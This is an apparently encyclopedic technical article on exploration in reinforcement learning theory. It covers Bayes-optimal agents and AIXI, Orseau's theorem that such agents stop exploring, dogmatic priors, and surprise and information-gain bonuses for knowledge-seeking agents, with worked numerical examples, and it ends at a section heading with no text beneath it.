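# Exploration Bonuses in the Value Functions of Optimal Agents

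## How an ideal agent's value function works

An exploration bonus is a reward that an agent computes from its own experience or beliefs, in addition to any reward the task supplies. It is usually given for meeting something new or learning something. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many researchers also call it "intrinsic reward". They add these bonuses because reward is rare in many tasks, and an agent that only repeats what has worked so far may never find anything better.

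An agent that explores forgoes reward it could have had at once, and it may end up somewhere it cannot leave. Decision theory determines how much exploration is worthwhile despite these drawbacks for an idealised agent, one with definite beliefs about the world and no limit on computation. Such an agent needs no exploration bonus, because the prospect of learning already raises its estimate of its future reward. Any effect of a bonus would be in addition to this.

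### Histories, environments and beliefs

At step t the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. The sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far is the history, h. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, after any history. An environment, ν, is a rule that gives the probability of each percept after any history and action. The agent does not know the true environment, μ.

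*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) assumes finitely many actions and percepts, and rewards between 0 and 1. Together with discounting, explained below, these assumptions guarantee that an optimal policy exists. The environment can otherwise be almost anything: its next percept may depend on events long past, and it may contain traps, which permanently remove options the agent had before.

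The agent starts with a list of candidate environments and a prior, a positive weight w(ν) for each candidate, with the weights adding up to 1. After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that percept, and then rescales:

w(ν | h a e) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

The new weights are the posterior. The denominator is the mixture, ξ, the agent's overall prediction:

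ξ(e | h, a) = Σ over ν of w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

The mixture is also an environment, so the agent can plan in it as if it were the real one. The theory assumes that the real environment, μ, is on the list, which is a mild assumption when the list is very long.

### Discounting and value

A sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite. To avoid this, the agent gives the reward at step t a discount weight γₜ, chosen so that all the weights have a finite total. Let Γₜ be the sum of the weights from step t onwards. The value of policy π in environment ν, after a history h that ends just before step t, is

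V(π, ν | h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … | h]

where E is the expectation when π acts in ν. The best attainable value, V∗(ν | h), is the highest that any policy reaches from h.

Dividing by Γₜ keeps values between 0 and 1 and does not change which policy is best. Without the division, all values would shrink towards zero over time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that any two policies would then end up equally good. This would make theorems about the long run trivial.

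The discount weights also determine how far ahead the agent needs to look. The effective horizon is the number of steps after which the remaining weight is at most a small fraction ε of Γₜ. An agent that ignores everything beyond this horizon misjudges a value by at most ε. Under geometric discounting, where γₜ = γᵗ with constant γ < 1, the effective horizon never changes. It is 459 steps when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. With weights such as 1/t², the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, finds some appeal in this because people seem rarely to plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived.

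### Planning through one's own learning

An agent is Bayes-optimal if it maximises value in its mixture. For geometric discounting, its value satisfies a recursion:

V∗(ξ | h) = max over a of Σ over e of ξ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ) · r + γ · V∗(ξ | h a e)]

Writing the recursion out step by step gives an alternation of maximising and averaging, which computer scientists call expectimax:

V∗(ξ | h) = (1/Γₜ) · max over aₜ, Σ over eₜ, max over aₜ₊₁, Σ over eₜ₊₁, … of (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …) · ξ(eₜ eₜ₊₁ … | h, aₜ aₜ₊₁ …)

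The agent maximises over its actions and averages over the percepts it might receive. The choice of aₜ₊₁ is inside the sum over eₜ, so the agent can choose a different second action for each first percept. The probabilities also change along each branch, because the mixture after h a e uses the posterior that e would produce. The agent therefore evaluates later actions using the beliefs it would have after receiving e.

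In a small example, an agent pulls one of two levers at each of two steps, and both rewards count equally. The sure lever always pays 0.52. The uncertain lever pays 1 or 0. In a rich environment it pays 1 with probability 0.8, and in a poor environment with probability 0.2. The agent gives each environment a prior weight of 0.5, so one pull of the uncertain lever has an expected reward of 0.5, slightly less than the sure lever's. If the agent had to fix both actions in advance, its best plan would be to pull the sure lever twice, for a total of 1.04.

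Suppose the agent pulls the uncertain lever first. If it sees a 1, which has probability 0.5, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the rich environment to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8. The expected reward of pulling the same lever again is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it sees a 0, the weight falls to 0.2 and the expected reward to 0.32, so the agent switches to the sure lever.

| First action and result | Probability | Weight of rich environment | Best second action | Expected second reward |
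|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure lever, 0.52 | 1 | 0.5 | Sure lever | 0.52 |
| Uncertain lever, 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Uncertain lever | 0.68 |
| Uncertain lever, 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Sure lever | 0.52 |

Starting with the uncertain lever is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 1.10, against 1.04 for starting with the sure one. (Normalised, these are 0.55 and 0.52.) The agent gives up 0.02 of expected reward at the first step and gains 0.08 at the second, so it prefers the uncertain lever without any separate bonus for exploring.

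The agent explores only when the information is worth more than the immediate reward it gives up. If the sure lever gave more than 0.56, the agent would lose more reward by exploring than it would gain from the information, so it would choose the sure lever. It would do the same if the second reward counted for less than a quarter of the first. If the sure lever gave 0.70, neither result could change the second action, so the information would be worth nothing. Bayes' rule would still change the agent's beliefs just as much, so a bonus for information gain, which rewards the change in beliefs itself, would be as large as before.

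*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the value of information as the best expected return from the current state given the history, minus the best expected return from the same state under the initial beliefs. In the lever example, it is 0.16 after a 1 and zero after a 0, which averages to the 0.08 found above. It would also be zero for watching television that taught the agent nothing useful. Finding that a section of a maze is empty has positive value because it leaves the agent a smaller area to search.

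Consider a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. In 90% of cases the weed is the best food around, and in 10% a neighbouring bush is better. Eating the weed gives a reward of 21, and crawling to the bush carries a penalty of 5. A caterpillar that cares enough about the future explores the bush, because it can stay there if the food is better and otherwise return to the weed for good. A more impatient caterpillar eats the weed. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general rule that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that keeps the agent from achieving higher future return.

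So the Bayes-optimal agent explores as well as exploits. Leike often treats it as a pure exploiter for convenience, but adds that it explores whenever exploring is Bayes-optimal. It still earns less than an agent that knows the environment. In the lever example, an informed agent would earn 1.60 in the rich environment and 1.04 in the poor one, an average of 1.32, compared with 1.10 for the Bayes-optimal agent. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, note that the informed agent's expected performance is always an upper bound on the Bayesian agent's, which the Bayesian agent reaches if, for instance, its prior admits only the true model. The gap is typically widest early on, when, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, the agent still has to explore.

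### AIXI and the Bayes-adaptive MDP

The definitions don't specify which environments go on the list or what weights they get. Hutter proposed the most general answer, an agent called AIXI that considers every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program can produce. (The exact class is slightly wider and includes environments that may stop responding.) An environment's prior weight is about 2 to the power −K, where K is the length of the shortest program for it, so simple environments start with much more weight than complicated ones.

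According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments under these weights, though other agents may do better in particular ones. The same is true in the lever example, where the Bayes-optimal plan earns only 0.656 in the poor environment, while pulling the sure lever twice would have earned 1.04.

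No computer can run AIXI. Leike proved that even an endless series of approximations cannot converge to its exact policy, although one can converge to a policy whose value is within any fixed ε of the best. AIXI is still useful as a limiting case, because if a difficulty remains for an agent that has unlimited computation and gives every computable world some prior probability, more computing power will not remove it.

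At the other end of the scale is the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Suppose the states are finite in number and the agent can see them, but does not know the transition probabilities. The problem then becomes a Bayes-adaptive MDP: an ordinary decision problem whose state is a pair, the physical state s and the agent's belief b. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the pair a hyperstate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the value, without the normalising factor, as

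V∗(s, b) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ · Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, b, a) · V∗(s′, b′)]

Here R is the expected reward, P is the average of the transition probabilities under belief b, and b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the agent moves from s to s′. In simple cases, b is a table of counts of past transitions. The two levers are an example with a single physical state, where only the belief and the number of steps left can change.

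This turns learning into planning, since the agent knows exactly how each observation would change its beliefs. The planning takes a great deal of computation because the number of possible beliefs multiplies with every step. Guez and colleagues approximated it by simulating many futures, each in one environment drawn from the current beliefs. They compared this with a method that needs less computation, which plans in the average environment and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. On a small test problem called Double-loop, the approximate planner scored 387.6 and the bonus method 386. In a larger maze, they scored 965 and 185. These results cover only a few test problems, but they show that a bonus can be a poor substitute for working out how the information would be used.

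Common learning algorithms don't account for the value of information, so they need a substitute for it. Lidayan and colleagues give this as the reason novelty bonuses are popular. An ideal agent's value function already includes the value of information, so adding a bonus would count it twice.

### Optimality in the long run

Bayes-optimality is relative to a prior, and a badly chosen prior can make the agent behave badly. A more objective test is whether an agent eventually does as well as possible in every environment on the list. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions. Both use the shortfall at step t, the difference between the best attainable value and the agent's own:

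V∗(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h)

Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall to approach zero as t grows. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only the average shortfall over all steps so far to approach zero. In environments with chance events, each must hold with probability 1.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference between strong and weak optimality with a two-armed bandit whose levers give a reward of 1 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The best value is 2/3 at every step. A strongly optimal agent must pull the better lever with probability tending to 1, while a weakly optimal agent needs only the fraction of its pulls on that lever to tend to 1. Suppose an agent pulls the worse lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which is 11 times by step 1,024. It is weakly optimal but not strongly optimal under geometric discounting, because each pull of the worse lever lowers its value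 by the same (1 − γ)/3, however late it comes.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a looser standard that lets the shortfall stay as high as a small ε forever. This allows an agent to keep acting at random on a small, fixed share of its steps. Kim and Lee proved that one such agent, which predicts its own returns without a model of the environment, meets the standard if its set of possible predictors includes the correct one. The Bayes-optimal agent can fail even the weak test in the class of all computable environments, because it may stop exploring too soon.

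Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from the history it actually has. Hutter gave a simple example in which no agent could pass if the comparison began at the first step. One first action leads to heaven, with reward 1 for ever, and the other leads to hell, with reward 0 for ever. Two possible environments differ only in which action leads where, so whatever an agent does first, it ends up in hell in one of them. Hutter argued that it is fairer to count this as one wrong decision, made without the information needed for a right one, than as the loss of every later reward.

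This fairness leaves a serious gap in the guarantee. Once an agent is in hell, even the best policy from there earns nothing, so the shortfall is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged the problem and thought it unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. But Leike showed that if the agent can always recover from its mistakes, and the discounting meets some conditions, asymptotic optimality implies that the total reward lost since the start grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step approaches zero.

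### Two places for a curiosity term

A curiosity term can be added to the reward at each step. The agent then maximises the discounted total of r + λ · i, where r is the task reward, i is the intrinsic reward, and the bonus coefficient λ sets the weight of intrinsic reward relative to task reward. The expectimax calculation is unchanged, and the agent plans for future bonuses exactly as it plans for future task rewards. The Bayes-adaptive MDP suits this well because its state includes the agent's current belief, so a reward for learning can be a function of that belief. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines its intrinsic rewards this way.

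Suppose the sure lever now gives a reward of 0.60 per pull. Over two pulls, the expected total reward is 1.14 if the agent starts with the uncertain lever and 1.20 if it stays with the sure one, so the Bayes-optimal agent does not explore. A bonus of more than 0.06 for the first pull of the uncertain lever reverses that decision. The agent then gives up more task reward on the first pull than it can expect to gain from the information on the second.

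The alternative is to leave the value function unchanged and add a separate rule for when to explore. On most steps the agent follows the policy with the highest expected task reward, but when the rule is triggered, it switches for a while to a policy that seeks information. Cohen and colleagues describe two such agents. BayesExp explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, and Inq explores at random, with a probability that depends on the expected gain. With the sure lever at 0.60, such an agent would still value the two plans at 1.14 and 1.20, and would knowingly give up the difference whenever it explored.

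## Why the Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

As a Bayes-optimal agent becomes more certain, further information is usually worth less to it, so it may stop exploring for good. If it has not found the best policy by then, it never will. An exploration bonus is one way to keep it exploring.

### A payoff that may never come

Cohen and colleagues give an example that can be worked out by hand. At every step the agent chooses between a safe action, which always pays 1/2, and a risky action, which pays 0 before some step i and 1 from step i onwards. The agent observes only its rewards. It does not know i, and the risky action may never pay.

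The agent gives a prior weight of 1/2 to the environment in which the risky action never pays. It spreads the other half over the possible starting steps i = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

w(νᵢ) = 1 / (2(i + 1)(i + 2))

This gives 1/4 to a start at step 0, 1/12 to a start at step 1 and 1/24 to a start at step 2. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that always takes the safe action has a value of 0.5. Suppose it instead tries the risky action at step 0, stays with it if it pays, and otherwise returns to the safe action for good. With probability 1/4 it earns 1 at every step. With probability 3/4 it earns 0 once and 1/2 at every later step, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The value of this plan is

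0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

This is more than 0.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early in its life.

Now suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and receives 0. That result excludes every starting step up to 100. A weight of 1/2 remains on "never", and all the later starting steps together have a weight of 1/204. After rescaling, the agent gives a probability of 102/103 to "never" and 1/103 to a payoff that is still to come. If the agent tries again at a later step, the rest of its life is worth at most 0.45 in the first case and at most 1 in the second. The value of another trial is therefore at most

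(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

The safe action is worth 0.5, so the agent does not try again. The bound is loose because it assumes that any payoff still to come will have begun by the next trial. The safe action pays 1/2 in every environment on the list, so taking it does not change the agent's beliefs. If another trial is not worth making at step 101, it is therefore still not worth making at step 1,000,000.

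The agent also stops exploring after much earlier failures. After a failure at step k, the probability of a payoff still to come is 1/(k + 3), and the bound is below 0.5 whenever k is 9 or more. A more patient agent may keep trying for longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound falls below 0.5 only after a failure at step 99 or later. But for any constant discount factor below 1, a single failure ends exploration if it comes late enough.

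If the risky action starts to pay at step 150, the agent earns 1/2 per step from then on when it could earn 1, so it is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. To make the agent try the risky action once more after step 100, a one-off bonus would have to exceed about 0.45, almost as much as the reward of 0.5 that the agent gives up for the trial.

### Orseau's theorem

The example uses one prior and a short list of environments. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI, whose list contains every computable environment, would be weakly asymptotically optimal. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that neither AIXI nor any other Bayes-optimal agent with such a broad list has this property. Lattimore and Hutter called the result somewhat surprising, because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents handle exploration in a principled way.

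Leike states the theorem as follows. Take any list that includes all computable environments, and any prior that gives each of them a positive weight. Let π be a Bayes-optimal policy for that prior. Then the list contains an environment μ, and there is a step t₀, such that with probability 1

V∗(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h) = 1/2 at every step t ≥ t₀

The proof starts with a different environment, ρ, which never changes. In ρ, one action gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves the agent where it is. The other, exploratory action sends the agent down a corridor, where it receives 0 at every step until it exits. The later the agent enters, the longer the corridor is. If the agent enters at step t, the rewards after the corridor have at most 1/t of the remaining discount weight, so the agent's value on entering is at most 1/t. The optimal policy in ρ is never to enter, which has value 1/2.

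If the Bayes-optimal agent, acting in ρ, entered the corridor infinitely often, its true value at the moments of entry would shrink towards zero. A Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value as it follows that policy, so its estimates at those moments would also shrink towards zero.

After some step t₀, the agent never enters the corridor again. Everything it sees agrees with ρ, and ρ is deterministic, so the posterior weight of ρ never falls below its prior weight w(ρ). The agent can always stay out of the corridor for ever, which is worth 1/2 in ρ, so its estimate of its best value is always at least w(ρ)/2. If w(ρ) is 0.01, the estimate never falls below 0.005, yet the true value of entering at step 1,000 is at most 0.001. If the agent kept entering the corridor for ever, it would keep overestimating its own value, which contradicts the convergence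 of its estimates to the true value.

The environment μ is identical to ρ until t₀. From then on, the exploratory action always gives a reward of 1. Since μ is also computable, it is on the agent's list. But the agent could notice the change only by taking the exploratory action. Its history is the same in μ as in ρ, so it acts the same way and receives 1/2 forever when it could receive 1.

Orseau called this the "good enough effect". *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper about a software demonstration of such agents, describes the agent as eventually deciding that its current policy is "good enough" and that the expected payoff doesn't justify more exploration.

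The agent learns well from the evidence it has, but it can fail to gather enough. Leike explains that a Bayesian agent given the history of a policy that explores enough would learn enough to act optimally. In some kinds of environment, its own history is sufficient. Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its list contains only finite Markov decision processes in which it can get from any state to any other, and if its effective horizon grows without limit. In such environments, a complete search takes a fixed number of steps. As the horizon grows, that search takes up a smaller share of it, so the agent loses almost nothing by exploring again. If the horizon stays bounded, the guarantee fails even in these environments.

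### Priors that freeze the agent

Orseau proved that, for every prior, the agent misses out on reward in some environment. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that under some priors the agent may never explore at all.

AIXI's prior depends on the choice of programming language, because the length of the shortest program for an environment differs between languages. The choice matters little for an agent that only predicts a fixed sequence that a program can generate, since changing the language changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. AIXI has no such guarantee, because its beliefs affect its actions and its actions determine what evidence it will see.

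The construction works for any computable policy π and any small number ε. Start from an ordinary mixture ξ and define a punishing environment, which behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, it pays 0 for ever. The new prior divides the agent's belief between the punishing environment and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, so their weights are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). While the agent follows π, both give the same probability to every percept, and Bayes' rule leaves the weights unchanged. The agent then compares two options:

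- Following π is worth V(π, ξ | h), the value that π has in the ordinary mixture.
- Deviating is worth 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 in ξ, which gives at most ε/(1 + ε) overall. This is less than ε.

The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.01, π can be any policy that the agent expects to earn more than one hundredth of the maximum. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic because fear of punishment makes the agent conform to an arbitrary "dogmatic ideology". The punishment may not be real, but the agent could find that out only by deviating from π.

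Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and π is a policy that gets every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. In a bandit problem, AIXI can get stuck on any lever with a positive expected reward. An agent that looks only one step ahead succeeds at predicting sequences because it ignores later punishment.

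Leike and Hutter consider the programming languages behind these priors unnatural, but they found no satisfactory rule that excludes them. One could require that programs translate easily between a language and some ordinary one. But with ε = 0.01, ordinary programs need at most seven extra bits to run in the dogmatic language. The extra length needed in the other direction depends partly on the complexity of π, and a simple π adds little. The rule also requires choosing an ordinary language, which raises the same problem again.

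In the LessWrong forum discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant suggested that even if no prior is correct for everyone, there may be a right one for a particular person, which designers could extract and build into an agent. Another granted that there is a "fuzzy domain" of good universal priors. Neither offered a definition in that exchange.

These results weaken the case that AIXI is optimal. AIXI earns the highest average reward over all computable environments when they are weighted by its own prior. Leike and Hutter showed that under a different prior, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, comes close to the highest score under some prior.

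AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because whenever another policy chooses a different action, some environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the original policy's action and 0 forever after the other's. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of prior.

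*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent. It says AIXI fails to become asymptotically optimal because its prior might be badly chosen. This understates the problem, because Orseau's theorem applies to every prior, not only bad ones.

### Is stopping a mistake?

Whether an agent is wrong to stop depends on what an optimal agent ought to achieve. The main standards disagree about AIXI:

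| Standard | What it demands | Does AIXI meet it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimality | The highest value under the agent's own prior | Yes, by definition | Any computable policy comes close under some prior |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Yes | Every policy meets it |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average shortfall approaches zero in every environment | No | An agent caught in a trap can meet it |
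| Strong asymptotic optimality | The shortfall itself approaches zero in every environment | No | No deterministic agent can meet it under ordinary discounting |
| Sublinear regret | The total reward lost since the start grows more slowly than time | No | No agent can meet it in every environment if some contain traps |

Lattimore and Hutter proved the limit on deterministic agents with an argument similar to Orseau's. In one environment, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down" moves, because each one lowers its value. A second environment looks the same until the agent makes one such run, after which "down" gives a reward of 1, but the agent never discovers this. A randomised agent can avoid this failure by exploring with a probability that approaches zero, as Inq does in *A Strongly Asymptotically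 Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019).

Leike treats asymptotic optimality as the standard that matters. It does not depend on a prior, and only some agents meet it. The case against ceasing to explore then rests on three premises. The first is that an agent should do well in its actual environment, whatever it believes. The second is that this environment may be any computable one, including one that changes at any time. The third is that a loss late in the agent's life counts in full, because the definition of value rescales the discount weights at every step.

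If all three hold, the agent can never finish exploring. A path to a reward may have opened since its last search, so it has to search repeatedly, each time for an entire effective horizon. Leike and Hutter attribute the Bayesian agent's failure to discounting, which forces it to start exploiting before it has learned enough to overcome the biases of its prior.

Those who defend stopping argue that the agent must choose using only its current beliefs, that it should weigh a possible loss by its probability, and that its objective discounts distant rewards. In the delayed-payoff example, another trial after step 100 loses 0.05 of value with probability 102/103 and gains at most 0.5 with probability 1/103, so the expected loss is about ten times the largest possible expected gain.

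Cohen and colleagues call stopping reasonable, partly because exploration can destroy the agent. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something enormous. Leike and Hutter also have doubts about the asymptotic standard, since it can require actions that the agent expects to turn out extremely badly.

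Much of the disagreement is about time. Suppose that after the failure at step 100, the agent commits to further trials at steps 200, 400, 800 and so on, and stays with the risky action once it yields the payoff. It would find the payoff in every environment that has one. If there is none, the trials become so rare that the average shortfall still approaches zero, so the plan is weakly asymptotically optimal for this list of environments. Measured at step 101, the whole plan lowers the agent's value by less than three parts in a million, because discounting gives the future trials almost no weight.

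But discounting shrinks the possible gains just as much, so the plan is still slightly worse than never trying again. At step 200, the agent faces almost the full loss of 0.05 and has no reason to go through with the trial. Asymptotic standards have the opposite fault of ignoring any finite number of steps, so an agent could waste its first billion steps and still meet them. Leike acknowledges this mismatch between discounting, which favours the present, and standards that depend only on the distant future.

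The other point of disagreement is how far to trust the agent's beliefs. In the delayed-payoff example, the prior seems sensible and gives a probability of only 1/204 to a payoff that starts after step 100. Many people would accept that risk. But the defence that further trials are not worthwhile by the agent's own beliefs also applies to the agent with a dogmatic prior that predicts worse than chance. Stopping is therefore only as reasonable as the prior, and an agent that has stopped exploring may never see the evidence that would correct a bad one.

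## Rewarding surprise and rewarding information gain

Designers can keep an agent exploring by rewarding it for what it observes, whether or not the observation will help it earn task reward. Most of these bonuses reward surprise or information gain. Surprise is high when the agent thought an observation improbable, and information gain is high when an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The two differ when outcomes are random. An agent that knows a coin is fair still can't predict the next flip, but it learns nothing about the coin from seeing the result.

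### Surprise

The Shannon surprise of a percept e, after history h and action a, is

i(e) = −log ξ(e | h, a)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A percept to which the mixture gave a probability of 1/2 is worth 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/1,024 is worth 10 bits, and a certain one is worth nothing. The surprise that the agent expects before it acts is the entropy of its own prediction, a standard measure of uncertainty:

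Ent(ξ) = −Σ over e of ξ(e | h, a) · log ξ(e | h, a)

The Square form drops the logarithm:

i(e) = −ξ(e | h, a)

The Square reward is also higher for less probable percepts, but it always lies between −1 and 0. *AIXIjs* points out that for probabilities between 0.5 and 1, it is nearly the same as Shannon surprise apart from a constant. The two differ much more for rare events. If a percept's probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, its Shannon surprise rises by about 10 bits and its Square reward by less than 0.001.

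Shannon surprise has no upper limit, which is a problem for the many planning programs that need the range of possible rewards in advance to scale their estimates. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter derived bounds for the Square reward and information gain in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, but had to choose an arbitrary ceiling for Shannon surprise.

Few practical agents have a full mixture over environments, so they use quantities related to surprise that are easier to compute. A prediction-error bonus is the squared distance between a learned model's prediction and what the agent then observes. If the model's prediction is a Gaussian with fixed standard deviation σ, then −ln ξ equals the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so the bonus is Shannon surprise up to scaling and an additive constant.

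A count-based bonus rewards the agent for states or actions it has seldom tried, typically in proportion to 1/√n after n visits. It is related to surprise because an agent that estimates probabilities from frequencies also assigns low probability to things it has rarely seen. But the count bonus depends only on the number of visits, not on what the agent observes. For a fair coin, it falls to a tenth of its first value after 100 flips, while the surprise stays at 1 bit per flip. The count bonus loses this advantage if the agent watches random pictures on a screen and counts each new picture as a new state, because the pictures hardly ever repeat.

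### Information gain

Information gain measures the distance between the agent's beliefs before and after a percept. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions p and q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ over x of p(x) · log (p(x) / q(x))

It is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise. The information gain from e is the divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones:

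IG(e) = KL( w(· | h a e) ‖ w(· | h) )

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* uses this definition. *AIXIjs* instead defines the gain as the entropy of the old beliefs minus the entropy of the new ones, which is the fall in the agent's uncertainty. The two definitions can give different values for a single percept. Suppose an agent gives one of two environments a weight of 0.9, and a percept changes both weights to 0.5. The fall in entropy is −0.53 bits because the agent has become less certain, but the KL divergence is 0.74 bits because it measures how much the beliefs have changed. The definitions agree when averaged over the percepts that the agent expects, so an agent that maximises expected reward acts the same way under either.

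The average has a useful second form. Leaving out h and a for brevity, it starts as

E[IG] = Σ over e of ξ(e) · Σ over ν of w(ν | e) · log (w(ν | e) / w(ν))

Bayes' rule gives w(ν | e) / w(ν) = ν(e) / ξ(e), and therefore also ξ(e) · w(ν | e) = w(ν) · ν(e). Substituting both and changing the order of the sums gives

E[IG] = Σ over ν of w(ν) · Σ over e of ν(e) · log (ν(e) / ξ(e)) = Σ over ν of w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

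The agent thus expects to learn most from an action when its candidate environments predict different results. If they all make the same prediction, that prediction equals the mixture's, so every divergence is zero and the agent learns nothing, however random the result is.

The same quantity is the mutual information between the environment and the next percept, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) writes the objective of information-seeking agents in this form and traces such agents back to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995. Splitting the logarithm in the last formula also gives

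E[IG] = Ent(ξ) − Σ over ν of w(ν) · Ent(ν)

The first term is the expected surprise. The subtracted term is the expected noise, which is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew which environment it was in. Expected surprise is therefore expected information gain plus expected noise.

The forms agree for the uncertain lever from the earlier example, which pays 1 with probability 0.8 in a rich environment and 0.2 in a poor one. Before the first pull, the agent gives a payment a probability of 0.5, so it expects 1 bit of surprise. If it knew which environment it was in, it would still expect 0.722 bits, so the expected information gain is the remaining 0.278 bits. The change in beliefs gives the same answer, since either result moves the weights on the two environments from 0.5 each to 0.8 on one and 0.2 on the other, a divergence of 0.278 bits.

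*Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (2011) defines information gain as the decrease in "missing information", the gap between the agent's internal model and the truth. An agent cannot calculate this decrease directly because it does not know the truth. But for Markov decision processes with unknown transition probabilities, the agent can use a theorem in the paper and the data collected so far to calculate the expected decrease for each action before taking it.

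### A known coin and an unknown one

Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair. Each flip has a Shannon surprise of 1 bit and a Square reward of −0.5. No coin is less predictable under either measure, and both values stay the same even after a million flips. The agent's beliefs never change, so every flip has zero information gain.

Now suppose the agent knows nothing about the coin's bias and considers every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. After k heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin is in fact fair and the heads come out even, the agent expects the following from its next flip:

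| Flips so far | Expected surprise (bits) | Part that is noise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |

The first gain is close to the lever's only by coincidence. An agent rewarded for surprise values the thousandth flip as highly as the first, while one rewarded for information gain soon does better by looking elsewhere. Even the second agent doesn't ignore noise at once, because it first has to learn that what it sees is noise, as it does with the unknown coin. That can take a while if the source is complicated. For a screen that shows 1,001 different pictures in unknown proportions, the expected gain per viewing is eventually about 1,000 times that of the coin after the same number of observations.

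### Knowledge-seeking agents

A knowledge-seeking agent is the Bayes-optimal agent with an intrinsic reward in place of the task reward r. Like any Bayes-optimal agent, it plans several steps ahead, so it will cross a region with little intrinsic reward to reach one with more. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced the first of these agents and described it as halfway between AIXI and a system that only predicts, and as fully autonomous because nobody has to supply it with rewards. It doesn't have to balance exploration against exploitation because it only explores.

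Orseau's early agents, Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA, use the surprise rewards. He proved that they are strongly asymptotically optimal for their own rewards when every environment on the list is deterministic. This means that the learner's value approaches the value of an agent that knows what percepts its actions will bring but still receives rewards calculated from the learner's beliefs.

If every candidate environment is deterministic, each one allows only one result for a given action, so the mixture can be uncertain about the result only if the candidates disagree. The noise term is then zero, and expected Shannon surprise equals expected information gain. If the list includes environments with chance events, the agent can be rewarded for surprise that comes from chance alone, and the guarantee no longer holds.

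Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with information gain. Their agent, KL-KSA, works for any countable list of environments, including the list of all computable stochastic environments. It does not treat noise as information. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Orseau had earlier proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

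### Why the total must be finite

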